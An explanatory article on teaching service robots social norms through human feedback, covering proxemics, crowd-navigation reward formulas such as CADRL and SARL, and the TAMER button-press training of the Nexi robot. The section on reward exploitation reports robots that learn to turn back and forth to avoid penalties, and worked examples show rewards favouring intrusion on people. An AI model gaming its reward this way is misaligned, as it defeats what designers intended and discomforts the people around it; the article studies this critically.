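# Teaching robots social norms through human evaluative feedback

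## Social norms, reward functions and evaluative feedback

Service robots carry plates in restaurants, guide visitors round museums and drive parcels along pavements. They have to follow social norms as well as finish these tasks. A social norm is a shared, usually unwritten expectation about how to behave in a given setting, which people uphold by approving and disapproving of what others do. A robot taught norms through evaluative feedback learns from the same kind of approval and disapproval. The method comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error.

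### A robot at the table

A wheeled robot bringing coffee to a seated customer who is typing on her phone has to stop close enough for her to reach the cup, but no closer than she likes. It has to approach from a direction she finds comfortable, at a speed that neither startles her nor keeps her waiting, and at a moment when she wants the coffee. It also has to get her attention without interrupting what she is doing.

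Designers can settle some of this from experiments. The robot waiter in *One Soy Latte for Daniel* (2024) approaches customers from the side, stops at arm's length and turns round so that its tray faces them. The preference for the side goes back to two trials in *How May I Serve You?* (Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues, 2006). A robot brought a television remote control to volunteers sitting in a mock living room, approaching from the front, the left or the right. Across both trials, 59% of volunteers preferred the right, 28% preferred the left, and 80% liked the front least. The researchers had expected people to favour the front, where they could watch the robot the whole way.

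The same trials show that one norm can depend on another. In the laboratory round, 8 of 15 volunteers thought the robot stopped too close when it came from the front, but none thought so when it came from either side. A designer who set a single stopping distance would have got it wrong for one direction or the other.

Timing is harder to fix in advance. *A Service Robot in the Wild* (2024) compares three rules for a robot that offers chocolates: hold the box out all the time, offer it to anyone who comes within a set distance, or offer it only when software puts the probability that the person means to interact above 85%. In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers* (Nukala, Sushma and colleagues, 2025), 24 people played a typing game while a robot brought them cups. A sound on arrival produced slightly higher ratings than silence, but the difference was not statistically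 significant. When the robot carried two cups, speech caught participants' attention well, but they rated a picture on the robot's screen as the clearest sign of which cup to take. Designers may have no existing norm to look up, since, as Nukala and colleagues point out, people have long-settled rules for giving way to one another in a hallway but none yet for robots.

### What makes something a norm

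*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, something in a given context, where enough members of a community both follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. The formal version has five parts: the community, the context, the action, the force of the demand (from −1 for a strict prohibition to +1 for a strict requirement) and how widely people comply. The demand separates a norm, such as queuing, from a common preference, such as taking milk in coffee, which nobody insists that others share.

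Any robot that learns from people's reactions has trouble making that distinction. A customer may frown because the robot broke a shared norm or because the customer dislikes robots, and the frown looks the same in both cases.

Norms also vary by setting. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of settings such as a library and a restaurant and asked them to list either what people are supposed to do there or what they are not allowed to do. They took the ten most frequent answers of each kind for each of eight settings. Seventy of the 80 requirements and 37 of the 80 prohibitions appeared in only one setting. Free listing probably exaggerates the differences, since people with a minute to type will list whatever is distinctive about a place. In a second experiment, people accepted about half of the requirements they were shown from other settings. Even so, a robot that had learned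 the norms of a library would still have many to learn for a restaurant.

What people expect of a robot also depends on the person and the task, even with one robot in one restaurant. Most of the disabled diners in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) wanted human staff to greet them and wanted little social contact with the robot. Their other expectations varied. Some wanted the robot to carry a bag or a takeaway box, plan a safe way out or help with paying.

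### Proxemics

Researchers have measured distance more thoroughly than any other social norm. The standard scheme in proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another, comes from the anthropologist Edward Hall's *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). Hall described four zones: intimate distance, up to about 46 cm (18 inches); personal distance, from there to 1.2 m; social distance, used for impersonal business, to 3.7 m; and public distance, beyond that. A robot that hands over a cup at arm's length has therefore moved from the social zone into the personal zone, which people normally keep for friends. Where the robot waits beforehand also matters. Hall thought a receptionist sitting within about three metres of a stranger would feel practically obliged to talk.

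Robot designers have treated these zones as constants, which Hall did not intend. His subjects were healthy, middle-class adults, mainly from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States, and he warned that they did not represent even Americans in general. He added that noise and dim light usually bring people closer together, so the appropriate distances in a restaurant may differ between lunch and a loud evening.

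Later measurements support him on culture. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, asked 8,943 people in 42 countries to mark on a drawing how close another person could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. British respondents kept strangers about a metre away and Argentinians 76 cm, according to The Independent's *How personal space boundaries vary in different countries*. Sex made much less difference, with women keeping strangers roughly 4 cm further away than men did. Because respondents only marked a drawing, they may stand at different distances in practice. Preferences also change with events. During the COVID-19 pandemic, preferred distances rose by 54% worldwide, so a distance programmed into a robot in 2019 would have been wrong a year later.

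### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning describes the scene at the table with a few terms. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: where the robot is, where the customer is, whether she is looking down. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as rolling forward, waiting or speaking. The *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. After every action comes a *reward*, which is a single number, and learning consists of changing the policy until the rewards add up to as much as possible. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, give the sum as

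*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

where *R*₁ is the reward after the next action, *R*₂ the reward after the one following, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

An invented example shows how the rewards and the discount factor γ can determine whether a robot follows a norm. Suppose the designers give 10 points for delivering the coffee and take off 2 for rolling between the customer and her companion. The direct route takes three steps, with the intrusion on the second, and the polite route takes five. With γ at 0.9, the direct route scores −1.8 + 8.1 = 6.3 and the polite route 6.6, so the robot goes round. With γ at 0.8, the scores are 4.8 and 4.1, so the robot goes between them, even though the norm and the penalty are unchanged. If the designers forget the penalty, the direct route scores higher for any γ below 1.

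The robot has to estimate these totals. In Q-learning, the most common method in social robotics, it stores an estimate of the total for each action in each state. After each action, it moves that estimate slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action now available. Over many trials, a penalty for arriving too close therefore lowers the estimates for the steps that led there.

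A *hand-written reward function* is a formula, fixed by the designers before training, that scores the robot's behaviour. Formulas for driving through crowds typically reward progress and penalise collisions. Malle and colleagues doubt that norms fit easily into such formulas. Telling someone something politely has the same outcome as telling them bluntly, since the person now knows it either way, so a reward for that outcome cannot distinguish the two. The value of a saved kilowatt-hour is also fixed, whereas the value of following a norm is often vague and may shift. Malle and colleagues accept that a reward can score the listener's feelings too, but the robot then has to rely on people to find out what they feel.

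### Feedback and other ways of teaching

*Evaluative feedback* is a person's judgement of how good the robot's behaviour was. It doesn't tell or show the robot what to do instead. A *trainer* is anyone whose feedback the robot learns from, whether an engineer, a customer or a passer-by. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, distinguishes feedback, which comes after the act, from guidance, which comes before it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, classify people's input by intent and separate evaluating from instructing.

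A waiter could teach the robot where to stand at the table in four ways. Steering it to the right spot is a demonstration, saying "Come round to her left" is an instruction, and pushing it back ten centimetres is a correction. Pressing a thumbs-down button is evaluative feedback, which carries the least information of the four because it doesn't show what was wrong or what would have been better. Evaluative feedback can overlap with the other types, since "too close" is a judgement that also tells the robot which way to move.

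Evaluative feedback carries little information, but it has two advantages. Customers can judge how a robot approaches them without knowing how to operate one. Feedback also suits prohibitions, which Malle and colleagues consider hard to learn by observation because people who follow norms seldom do what is prohibited. A robot that observes good waiters will never see one stop 20 cm from a diner's face. Feedback can teach the robot not to do this, but only if it first tries or proposes it, so Malle and colleagues want the early lessons to take place in text or virtual reality.

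*Explicit feedback* is evaluative feedback that a person gives on purpose, by button, touch, speech or rating. *Implicit feedback* is evaluation that the robot infers from reactions not meant to teach it, such as a facial expression, a glance or a step back. Metz and colleagues instead count speech as implicit, because software has to interpret it first. For a robot among strangers, it seems more useful to classify feedback by whether the person meant to give it. Someone who says "that's near enough" wants the robot to take notice, while someone who leans back may only be stretching. Silence is also ambiguous. Metz and colleagues note that it can mean consent, but a customer absorbed in her phone may not have noticed the robot.

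Trainers can give feedback live, while the robot acts, or afterwards on recordings. People giving live feedback experience the robot's presence directly, but their feedback arrives late. If a customer frowns two seconds after the robot stops, the robot may already have lit its screen and spoken, and the learning software has to work out which of these actions she disliked. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. Akalin and Loutfi describe a remedy by Tseng and colleagues, who modelled how long people take to react and used the model to spread each piece of feedback over the robot's recent actions.

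Recordings largely avoid the delay, since a trainer can replay a clip before judging it. They also allow a *preference comparison*, in which the trainer picks the better of two recorded behaviours. A program can use many such comparisons to learn a *reward model*, a function that predicts how people would evaluate a behaviour. The robot can then train against this model without a person present. The weakness is that the trainer judges the robot's behaviour without experiencing the robot entering their own space.

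### Early work on interactive shaping

Interactive shaping means training a machine by live reward and punishment, much as people train animals. MINERVA, an early museum-guide robot that Thrun and colleagues described in 1999, learned from people who were not trying to teach it, adjusting its tours based on how many people were around it. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) set out a programme called socially guided machine learning, on the premise that people will teach machines as they teach one another and will expect the machines to respond as people do.

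To test how people use a reward signal, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and +1 with a mouse. The robot learned by Q-learning and treated every reward as an evaluation of what it had just done. All but one of the trainers succeeded, but they did not use the signal as the algorithm assumed. Fifteen of them rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. About 70% of the rewards were positive, and most trainers gave mostly positive rewards from the start, when the robot was still doing badly.

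Work with physical robots followed. In 2008 Barraquand and Crowley had people stroke a Sony robot dog for good behaviour and tap it for bad. People gave less feedback over time, so the researchers changed the algorithm to learn more slowly when it received none. By contrast, trainers in Thomaz and colleagues' game, Sophie's Kitchen, had given more rewards as the session went on, perhaps because they could see the robot improving.

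These findings raised the question of how a program should interpret a press of the "good" button mathematically. Knox and Stone, who had introduced the TAMER algorithm for learning from a trainer's approval in 2008, compared several answers in 2010. A program can add the press to the ordinary reward, or it can treat the press as an estimate of the action's long-run value. The choice matters because a trainer may approve of an action with its eventual outcome already in mind, and adding up future approval would then count that outcome twice. Broekens regarded the question as open.

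### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have since studied robots, trainers and the interfaces between them in several ways.

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of hand-written rewards for crowd navigation | Which norms a formula leaves out, and what a robot does as a result | Whether human feedback would supply them |
| Demonstration with a single trainer | That a robot can learn a norm from feedback at all | Whether other trainers would get the same result |
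| Laboratory experiment with the person served | Whether learning from that person improves the service | How customers behave when nobody has recruited them |
| Observation in a public place | How people react to a robot unprompted | Which feature of the robot caused the reaction |
| Simulation or offline study | How learning methods compare over many trials | How people respond to the robot in person |
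| Experiment on trainers | How far people agree with one another and with themselves | How well a robot trained by them would behave |
| Test of a trainer interface | Which ways of giving feedback people find quick and clear | Whether easier feedback makes for better manners |

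## What a hand-written reward leaves out: analysis of crowd navigation

Crowd navigation means getting a robot to a destination through a crowd of moving people. Several well-known systems use the same short reward formula, and readers can work out which behaviour it favours with simple arithmetic.

### The reward in CADRL, SARL and RGL

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the formula with a system called CADRL. "Deep" means that a neural network, rather than a stored table, estimates the total reward to come. A different Chen leads the teams behind the two successors, SARL and RGL. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, designed SARL to learn which of the people nearby matter most to the robot's path. RGL, from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Relational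 Graph Learning for Crowd Navigation*, also predicts how those people will move. Both teams kept the CADRL reward:

| What happens during a time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot hits a person | −0.25 |
| The gap *d* to the nearest person falls below 0.2 m | −0.1 + *d*/2 |
| The robot reaches its goal | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The program reads the table from the top and applies the first row that matches. The gap *d* is the distance in metres from the robot's edge to the person's edge.

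The penalty for a collision is a quarter of the reward for reaching the goal. The penalty for closeness falls from 0.1 when the robot is almost touching someone to 0.05 at 10 cm and zero at 20 cm. (The CADRL paper prints a minus sign before *d*/2, which would make the penalty grow as the robot backed away. This is presumably a misprint, since the SARL paper has a plus.) There is no separate penalty for time, so only the discount gives the robot a reason to hurry. This incentive was deliberate, as CADRL's stated aim was to reach the goal in the least expected time.

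The penalty applies only at distances well inside Hall's intimate zone, which extends to about 46 cm. A robot could cross a restaurant, passing one stranger after another at 21 cm, without incurring a penalty. When an early version of CADRL kept two simulated robots more than 40 cm apart, Chen and colleagues described the gap as "too much slack".

### Two routes past a person

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per step, an illustrative figure, and number the steps from zero as the CADRL paper does. On the short route, the robot passes a person at 10 cm on step 10 and arrives on step 20. It scores

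−0.05 × 0.99¹⁰ + 1 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.045 + 0.818 ≈ 0.77.

On the polite route it keeps its distance and arrives on step 30, which scores 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. The robot therefore cuts past.

This result depends on how long the intrusion lasts, because the penalty applies at every step. If the robot spends two steps at 10 cm, the short route scores about 0.73 and the detour scores higher.

The discount in the real systems favours the intrusion more strongly. SARL and RGL raise 0.9 to the power of the elapsed time multiplied by the robot's preferred speed. With steps of a quarter of a second and a preferred speed of 1 m/s, that comes to about 0.974 per step. The single-step intrusion then scores 0.55 and the detour 0.45. The robot could stay 10 cm from the person for three steps, or three quarters of a second, and still score higher than it would by taking the detour. Brushing past somebody walking the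 other way usually takes less time than that.

Suppose two people stand talking in the robot's way, with enough room between them for the robot to pass 0.25 m from each. Both gaps are above 0.2 m, so the robot gets no penalty for going between them. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, this route scores 0.82 if it takes 20 steps, while a 30-step route around the pair scores 0.74. Changing the discount factor cannot help, as with the coffee robot whose designers forgot the penalty.

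A reward like this one can fail in four ways. It may have no term for a norm, penalize violations too lightly, apply the same penalty in every setting, or reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

### Norms with no term

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) sets out eight principles that grew out of a research symposium: safety, comfort, legibility (moving so that people can tell where the robot is going), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative, and suiting behaviour to the context. The CADRL formula covers collisions, which are part of safety, and very close approaches, which are part of comfort. It has no term for calling out at a blind corner, letting someone into a lift first or keeping to the customary side of a hallway. It also has no term for whether two people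 are talking, which a robot must detect to pass politely between them, as Francis and colleagues point out.

Adding a term for conversations to SARL's reward would have no effect by itself, because the simulated people in its training never stop to talk. ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule, steers each of them from one side of a circle to the other, and none of them evaluates the robot.

These omissions are typical of the field. The survey *Sensing, Social, and Motion Intelligence in Embodied Navigation* (2025) describes a typical navigation reward as a weighted sum of terms for success and progress and penalties for safety and effort, with no term for courtesy. In *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, Kabir and Mysorewala (2025) compared more than 100 systems that use deep reinforcement learning and found no standard social measures for judging them. Without an agreed measure, designers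 cannot easily notice that a norm is missing.

### Weights that trade courtesy for speed

The formula penalizes coming too close, but the worked example shows that saving ten steps can outweigh the penalty. The same tradeoff appears in SARL's test results. Chen and colleagues tested several methods on 500 simulated crossings each and recorded the average score under the formula. ORCA, here controlling the robot with a little extra clearance, hit nobody and never came within 20 cm of anyone. It took 12.3 seconds on average and scored 0.284. CADRL hit someone in 3% of runs and spent 10% of its time too close, but it averaged 10.8 seconds and scored higher, at 0.291.

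The difference in score is small, and a robot can score high without being rude. The best version of SARL scored 0.334 with no collisions and spent 3% of its time too close to people. Still, anyone who chose between ORCA and CADRL by this reward would pick the robot that sometimes runs into people.

### Norms that change with context

Francis and colleagues treat the first seven of their principles as goals for the robot to balance, and the eighth, context, as what determines how to balance them. A hospital robot should put speed ahead of politeness when rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, but not when delivering post in the same corridor. People accept smaller distances in a lift than in a lobby, and a robot should perhaps drive more slowly in a nursery than in an office with the same floor plan. The number 0.2 in the formula cannot be right for all these situations.

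A hand-written reward that sets one personal distance cannot be right for everyone in a room. In the simulations for *Socially Integrated Navigation* (2024), every person had a personal space of a different size, which the robot could not see. A robot that adapted its behaviour to individuals intruded less often and navigated better than one with fixed social behaviour.

Timing is also a problem, because the formula adds up penalties step by step as if every step mattered equally. Francis and colleagues doubt that a step-by-step score makes a good reward unless its sum reflects how well the whole task went, which they say it generally does not. A diner may not mind the robot passing close to her chair, but she will mind if it does so just as she stands up.

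One remedy is to let the weights change after training. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, trained a policy that accepts new weights while it runs. One AI model describes the scene from the robot's camera, including the type of room, the lighting and whether people are present. A second turns users' remarks into written rules, and a third converts the rules that apply into weights. The weights therefore come from people's comments instead of a formula, but the designers still choose the list of objectives, such as speed and distance from people, so the weights cannot express a norm outside that list.

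### Reward exploitation

Reward exploitation means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) gives the example of robots that learn from the CADRL formula to turn through 180 degrees repeatedly to avoid collisions and penalties for closeness. The formula has no term for turning. SARL's simulator also lets the robot move in any direction and reach any speed instantly, so the robot loses only time by doubling back.

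The same behavior is awkward in the real world. Wang and colleagues tested SARL on a physical robot among ten volunteers, and to protect the hardware they made the robot stop whenever its policy called for a turn of more than 90 degrees. One volunteer complained that the SARL robot "always stopped immediately", which they found unnerving and annoying. Volunteers noticed fewer sudden stops from a robot that had learned from preference comparisons.

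Wang and colleagues partly attribute the difference to reward exploitation. This is plausible, but their safety rule may have caused some of the stops by reacting to the sharp turns, and they don't report the number of stops or sharp turns. The test shows that a policy can seem efficient in simulation but unpleasant in a real room, though not how much of the unpleasantness came from the reward.

### How designers arrive at a bad reward

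Reward designers mostly work by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. The teams behind eight of them explained how they designed their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers at the centre of the analysis fully specified its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run. These details matter because, in the worked example, the discount factor alone determined how long crowding somebody was worthwhile for the robot.

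Trial and error fits a reward to the scenes that the designers tried. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe how designers usually picture some training scenes, make sure the reward works in them, and then release a machine that meets other scenes. They suggest that the machine should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designers wanted, and act cautiously wherever that evidence fits several aims. A robot trained in a simulator without conversations would then treat the missing penalty as leaving it uncertain whether it may interrupt one, not as permission to do so, though it would still need some way to recognise a conversation.

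Choosing harder test scenes doesn't reliably expose the faults. In simulations for *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars, a kind of scene that counts as easy by standard measures of difficulty.

Testing robots on coworkers can also be misleading. Francis and colleagues relay reports of robots that had a good record around their developers but then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way.

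*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers designers a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. To check the CADRL formula, somebody would watch the robot take both routes past the talking pair and say which was better. The score can mislead designers if people's stated preferences differ from what they really think.

### Adding more terms

The obvious way to add a missing norm is to write a reward term for it, and in one case this worked well. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) tried to teach CADRL to keep to one side. They argued that specifying exactly how people walk is hard, but specifying what they should not do is easy. Their version, SA-CADRL, loses points if, for example, an oncoming person is between one and four metres ahead and up to two metres to the robot's right.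 The robot avoids the penalty by moving over so the person passes on its left. Mirroring the zones teaches it to keep left instead.

Under the original CADRL, robots already tended to pass on a particular side, but the side was inconsistent. Two similar robots passed on the right, while two robots of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. With the added penalty, robots kept to the chosen side in all the validation test cases, although larger penalty zones could make training unstable.

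Keeping right suits a hand-written reward because a program can detect a violation from positions and headings alone. It is much harder to detect whether two people are talking or whether a line of people is a queue.

Designers have kept adding terms. *HEIGHT* (2024) penalizes the robot for spinning and for taking time, and rewards progress towards the goal. Its penalty for closeness is the same for people and walls. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) introduces a reward for yielding to a pedestrian who crosses the robot's path. It also penalizes the robot more for driving into someone it could have yielded to than for a collision it had little chance to prevent. Here too, the designers chose the weights by trial and error, based on preliminary training runs.

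*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) still uses the CADRL formula, with the same 0.2 m threshold, and adds terms for progress and smooth turning. A comparison of three of these rewards shows how much designers differ in the penalty they assign to the same behavior.

| Reward | Arriving | Hitting a person | Almost touching a person, per step | Almost touching, as a share of arriving |
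|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL, SARL and RGL | 1 | −0.25 | −0.1 | 10% |
| *HEIGHT* | 20 | −20 | −0.25 | 1.25% |
| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* | 1 | −0.5 | −0.025 | 2.5% |

Both newer designs penalize collisions more heavily than the original does, and near misses more lightly. The shares are only a rough guide, since other reward terms also affect the robot's behavior. HEIGHT's robot, for instance, gets no progress bonus while it is too close to someone.

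### A comparison of social rewards from 2026

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, tested whether a better distance term would help. They compared four rewards: one with no social term, one based on distance, one based on how fast the robot and a person approach each other, and a new one based on Hall's zones. The new reward surrounds each person with a field that fades smoothly over several metres. The robot loses points when the total strength of the fields around it rises and gains points when it falls. They trained two existing navigation systems with each reward and tested them among 15 simulated people, in an open space and in a corridor.

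The reward based on Hall's zones did best overall on the social measures. With this reward, one of the two systems spent 5.5% of its time in the corridor within 45 cm of someone, down from 10.9% with no social term. It also reached its goal in 74% of runs, up from 72%, but took about a second longer.

Even with the new reward, the two systems collided with someone in 20% and 23% of corridor runs. The social measures were mostly distances, which the new reward also scores, and no human judged the results. Raising the weight on the social term made the robots keep further away from people, but past a certain point they reached their goals less often because they avoided gaps they could have used.

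The term's net penalty for an intrusion is also surprisingly small. Because the term responds to changes in cost, a robot that enters someone's space loses points and then recovers nearly all of them on leaving. Without the discount, the loss and gain would cancel exactly. The improvement therefore probably comes more from the frequent, immediate signal the term gives during training than from any lasting penalty for the intrusion.

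Soualhi and colleagues also tried a version whose penalty depended on which way each person was walking. It did worse, with one system spending 11.7% of its time within 45 cm of people in the open space, up from 6.6%. This was probably because the penalty changed abruptly as people turned, which made it harder to learn from. Yet direction matters to people. The seated volunteers in Dautenhahn and colleagues' trials liked an approach from the front least. The reward that ignored direction was easier to learn from but left this norm out, and neither version taught the robots to keep farther from people's fronts than from their backs.

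### Social forces and fixed readings of faces

An older approach is the social-force model, which Helbing and Molnár proposed for pedestrians in 1995. In this model, a destination pulls each walker forward while other people and obstacles push the walker away. A robot can steer by these forces directly, or its designers can include them in the reward. The reward in *OpenSocInt* (2026), a training environment for social navigation, includes a repulsive force with a weight of −100, along with 500 points for arriving and −500 for a collision.

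The forces produce smooth avoidance from a few intuitive rules, but someone has to set their strength and range. In the SA-CADRL paper, Chen and colleagues doubt that people follow such precise geometric rules. They note that the right settings vary considerably between pedestrians and that the resulting paths can swing from side to side. Kabir and Mysorewala consider these force models severely limited in crowds.

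In *Adaptive Social Force Window Planner with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a robot learns to adjust the settings as it moves. It learns from another hand-written reward, also a weighted sum, so the designers still have to decide how much weight to give courtesy. The basic social force model pushes the robot away from each person separately, so it has no force that protects the space between two people talking.

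*A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) tested a fixed formula that scores people's reactions instead of their distance. Software estimates emotions from faces and voices, and the formula turns these estimates into a reward, on the theory that simple expressions mean much the same in every culture. The test used 437 ten-second YouTube clips, which people had labelled by how desirable it would be for a robot to have caused the scene. The formula's scores correlated with the labels at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

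That is a moderate result on easy material, since many of the scenes were presumably emotional (the search terms included "crying" and "debate"). The formula made its worst errors on neutral scenes, often labelling excitement as fear or anger. These errors matter because a robot in a restaurant mostly sees neutral faces. Kingsford could not test the reward on a robot because of COVID restrictions.

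### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. The designers list features of a path, such as its length, its smoothness and its smallest gap to a person. People then demonstrate good paths, often by steering the robot themselves. The program searches for feature weights that would make those paths score well, and the robot trains on the resulting reward. Nobody has to guess the weights, so this directly addresses the problem of giving courtesy too little weight.

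Learning from demonstrations helps less with missing norms, because the designers still choose the features. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) models pedestrians' behaviour with features such as avoiding needless acceleration, obstacles and the area in front of the robot. If no feature represents conversations, the model cannot learn that people walk round them, however many demonstrations it gets.

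The demonstrations also cause problems. According to the SA-CADRL paper, measurements such as the gap people leave vary from person to person, and even between runs by the same person, so it is doubtful that the inferred reward would hold in a new place. Wang and colleagues add that good demonstrations are expensive and rarely include failures. A robot that has never seen a collision may learn to value comfort but not safety. Malle and colleagues see the same difficulty in learning prohibitions by observation.

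### Where fixed rules work

The strongest argument for a hand-written reward is that people can read it. Anyone can find the flaw in the CADRL formula with a few lines of arithmetic, change 0.2 m to 0.5 m and calculate the effect. Designers can test a neural network reward model on examples, but they cannot read from it how heavily it will penalize passing between two people. Sethuraman and colleagues try to preserve readability by storing what users tell the robot as plain sentences that users can inspect and edit.

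Fixed scores are also easy to compute and repeatable. Francis and colleagues recommend a standard set, including collisions, time to the goal and smallest distance to a person, for comparing systems and filtering out bad policies in simulation. They do not think these scores can settle whether a robot is sociable, and would judge that by people's reactions or a measure learned from them.

Fixed rules are best suited to safety, but the most important ones should not be left to a reward. As Soualhi and colleagues acknowledge, a reward encourages good behaviour without guaranteeing it. When a penalty is just one term in a sum, the robot will accept it if the gain is large enough, as it does in the worked example. A hard limit in the robot's control software blocks the action whatever the robot would gain. Sethuraman and colleagues accordingly treat avoiding collisions as non-negotiable and let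 users' preferences adjust only the rest. A robot should not have to learn from a customer's reaction that it should not run into her. But a limit that stops the robot 20 cm from anyone would still let it roll between two people who are talking.

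## Demonstrations with a single trainer: teaching distance by button press

A hand-written reward requires someone to express courtesy as a number. A customer could instead press one button when the robot stands where she likes and another when it doesn't, and leave the program to work out the distance. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes how a robot called Nexi learned to keep a conversational distance this way. The trainer had in mind about two feet (61 cm), which falls in Hall's personal zone, but nobody wrote that figure into the program.

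### Nexi and its five behaviours

Nexi was a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that moved on two powered wheels. It learned to position itself relative to an object that the trainer could move around the floor. Infrared cameras tracked the robot and the object, and the program used only the object's distance from Nexi and its angle from the direction Nexi was facing. At each step Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still.

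The trainer held a presentation remote. One button gave Nexi a reward of +1 and another gave −1, and the robot received no other reward. A third button switched learning on and off, and a fourth let the trainer stop the robot if it was about to hit something.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach it and stop just in front | 27.3 | 38.5 |
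| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move away from the object when it is behind, as if a magnet were repelling it | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Active training excludes periods when the trainer had switched learning off. The same program learned all five behaviours, and the trainer changed only which actions he rewarded and how he moved the object. The study's main result is that people can change what a robot does by changing their feedback, without anyone rewriting its software.

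### Assigning credit for a press

The program was TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It matches each button press to the actions it evaluates, learns to predict the trainer's presses, and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

The first stage is needed because a press always comes a little late. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that each press refers to a single action, but that the program can't be sure which one. They describe the trainer's delay by a probability density *f*. If an action began *b* seconds before the press and ended *a* seconds before it, its share of the credit is

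*c* = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *x* = *a* to *x* = *b*.

This is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action. The shares of all recent actions add up to 1.

Nexi's program treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely and all others as impossible. (Knox and Stone set the lower limit because people can hardly react faster than that.) A press at 10.0 seconds therefore refers to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. Suppose Nexi switched from moving forward to turning right at 9.4 seconds. Moving forward fills 0.2 of the 0.6 seconds in that window, so it gets one third of the credit, and the turn gets the other two thirds. A press of +1 then adds 0.33 to the score for moving forward and 0.67 to the score for turning.

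A second press at 10.1 seconds shifts the window by a tenth of a second, so the split becomes one sixth and five sixths. The two scores are now 0.5 and 1.5. Trainers can therefore express strong approval by pressing several times in quick succession, even though each press is worth only 1. Nexi's actions lasted at least 1.5 seconds, so a single press never covered more than two of them. The full algorithm has two other minor settings, which the Nexi paper lists without explaining, so the actual scores may have differed a little from this calculation.

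### Predicting approval and choosing an action

Credit assignment produces a list of examples, each consisting of a situation, an action and a score. The program then fits a function, the reward model, to these examples. Fitting a function to examples with known answers is called supervised learning.

Nexi's reward model used *k*-nearest neighbours. To predict approval for moving forward, the program looked up earlier occasions when Nexi moved forward, picked the *k* occasions when the object was in the most similar position, and averaged their scores. It set *k* to the square root of the number of recorded occasions, rounded down. It also shrank each score towards zero, with more shrinkage for less similar situations. With distance and angle rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a score from a situation *d* away normally counted for 1 − *d*/2 of its value.

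Suppose Nexi has moved forward ten times, so that *k* is 3, and the three closest occasions scored +1, +1 and −1 at differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The prediction is

(0.95 − 0.80 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.35.

One mistaken −1 lowered the prediction but did not reverse it. The shrinking has a similar purpose. Without it, a few harsh early presses could stop Nexi from ever trying an action again.

Nexi then takes the action with the highest prediction. If several are tied, it repeats its last action, because whenever it changes actions, a button press may be credited to the wrong one. At the start, all predictions are zero, so it picks an action at random and repeats it until the trainer responds.

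Punishment makes the robot try something else, so TAMER usually needs no random exploration. If Nexi rolls too close to the object, the trainer presses −1 until the predicted feedback for moving forward at that distance drops below the predicted feedback for staying still. The conversational distance Nexi learns is the point where the prediction for staying still becomes higher than the prediction for moving forward.

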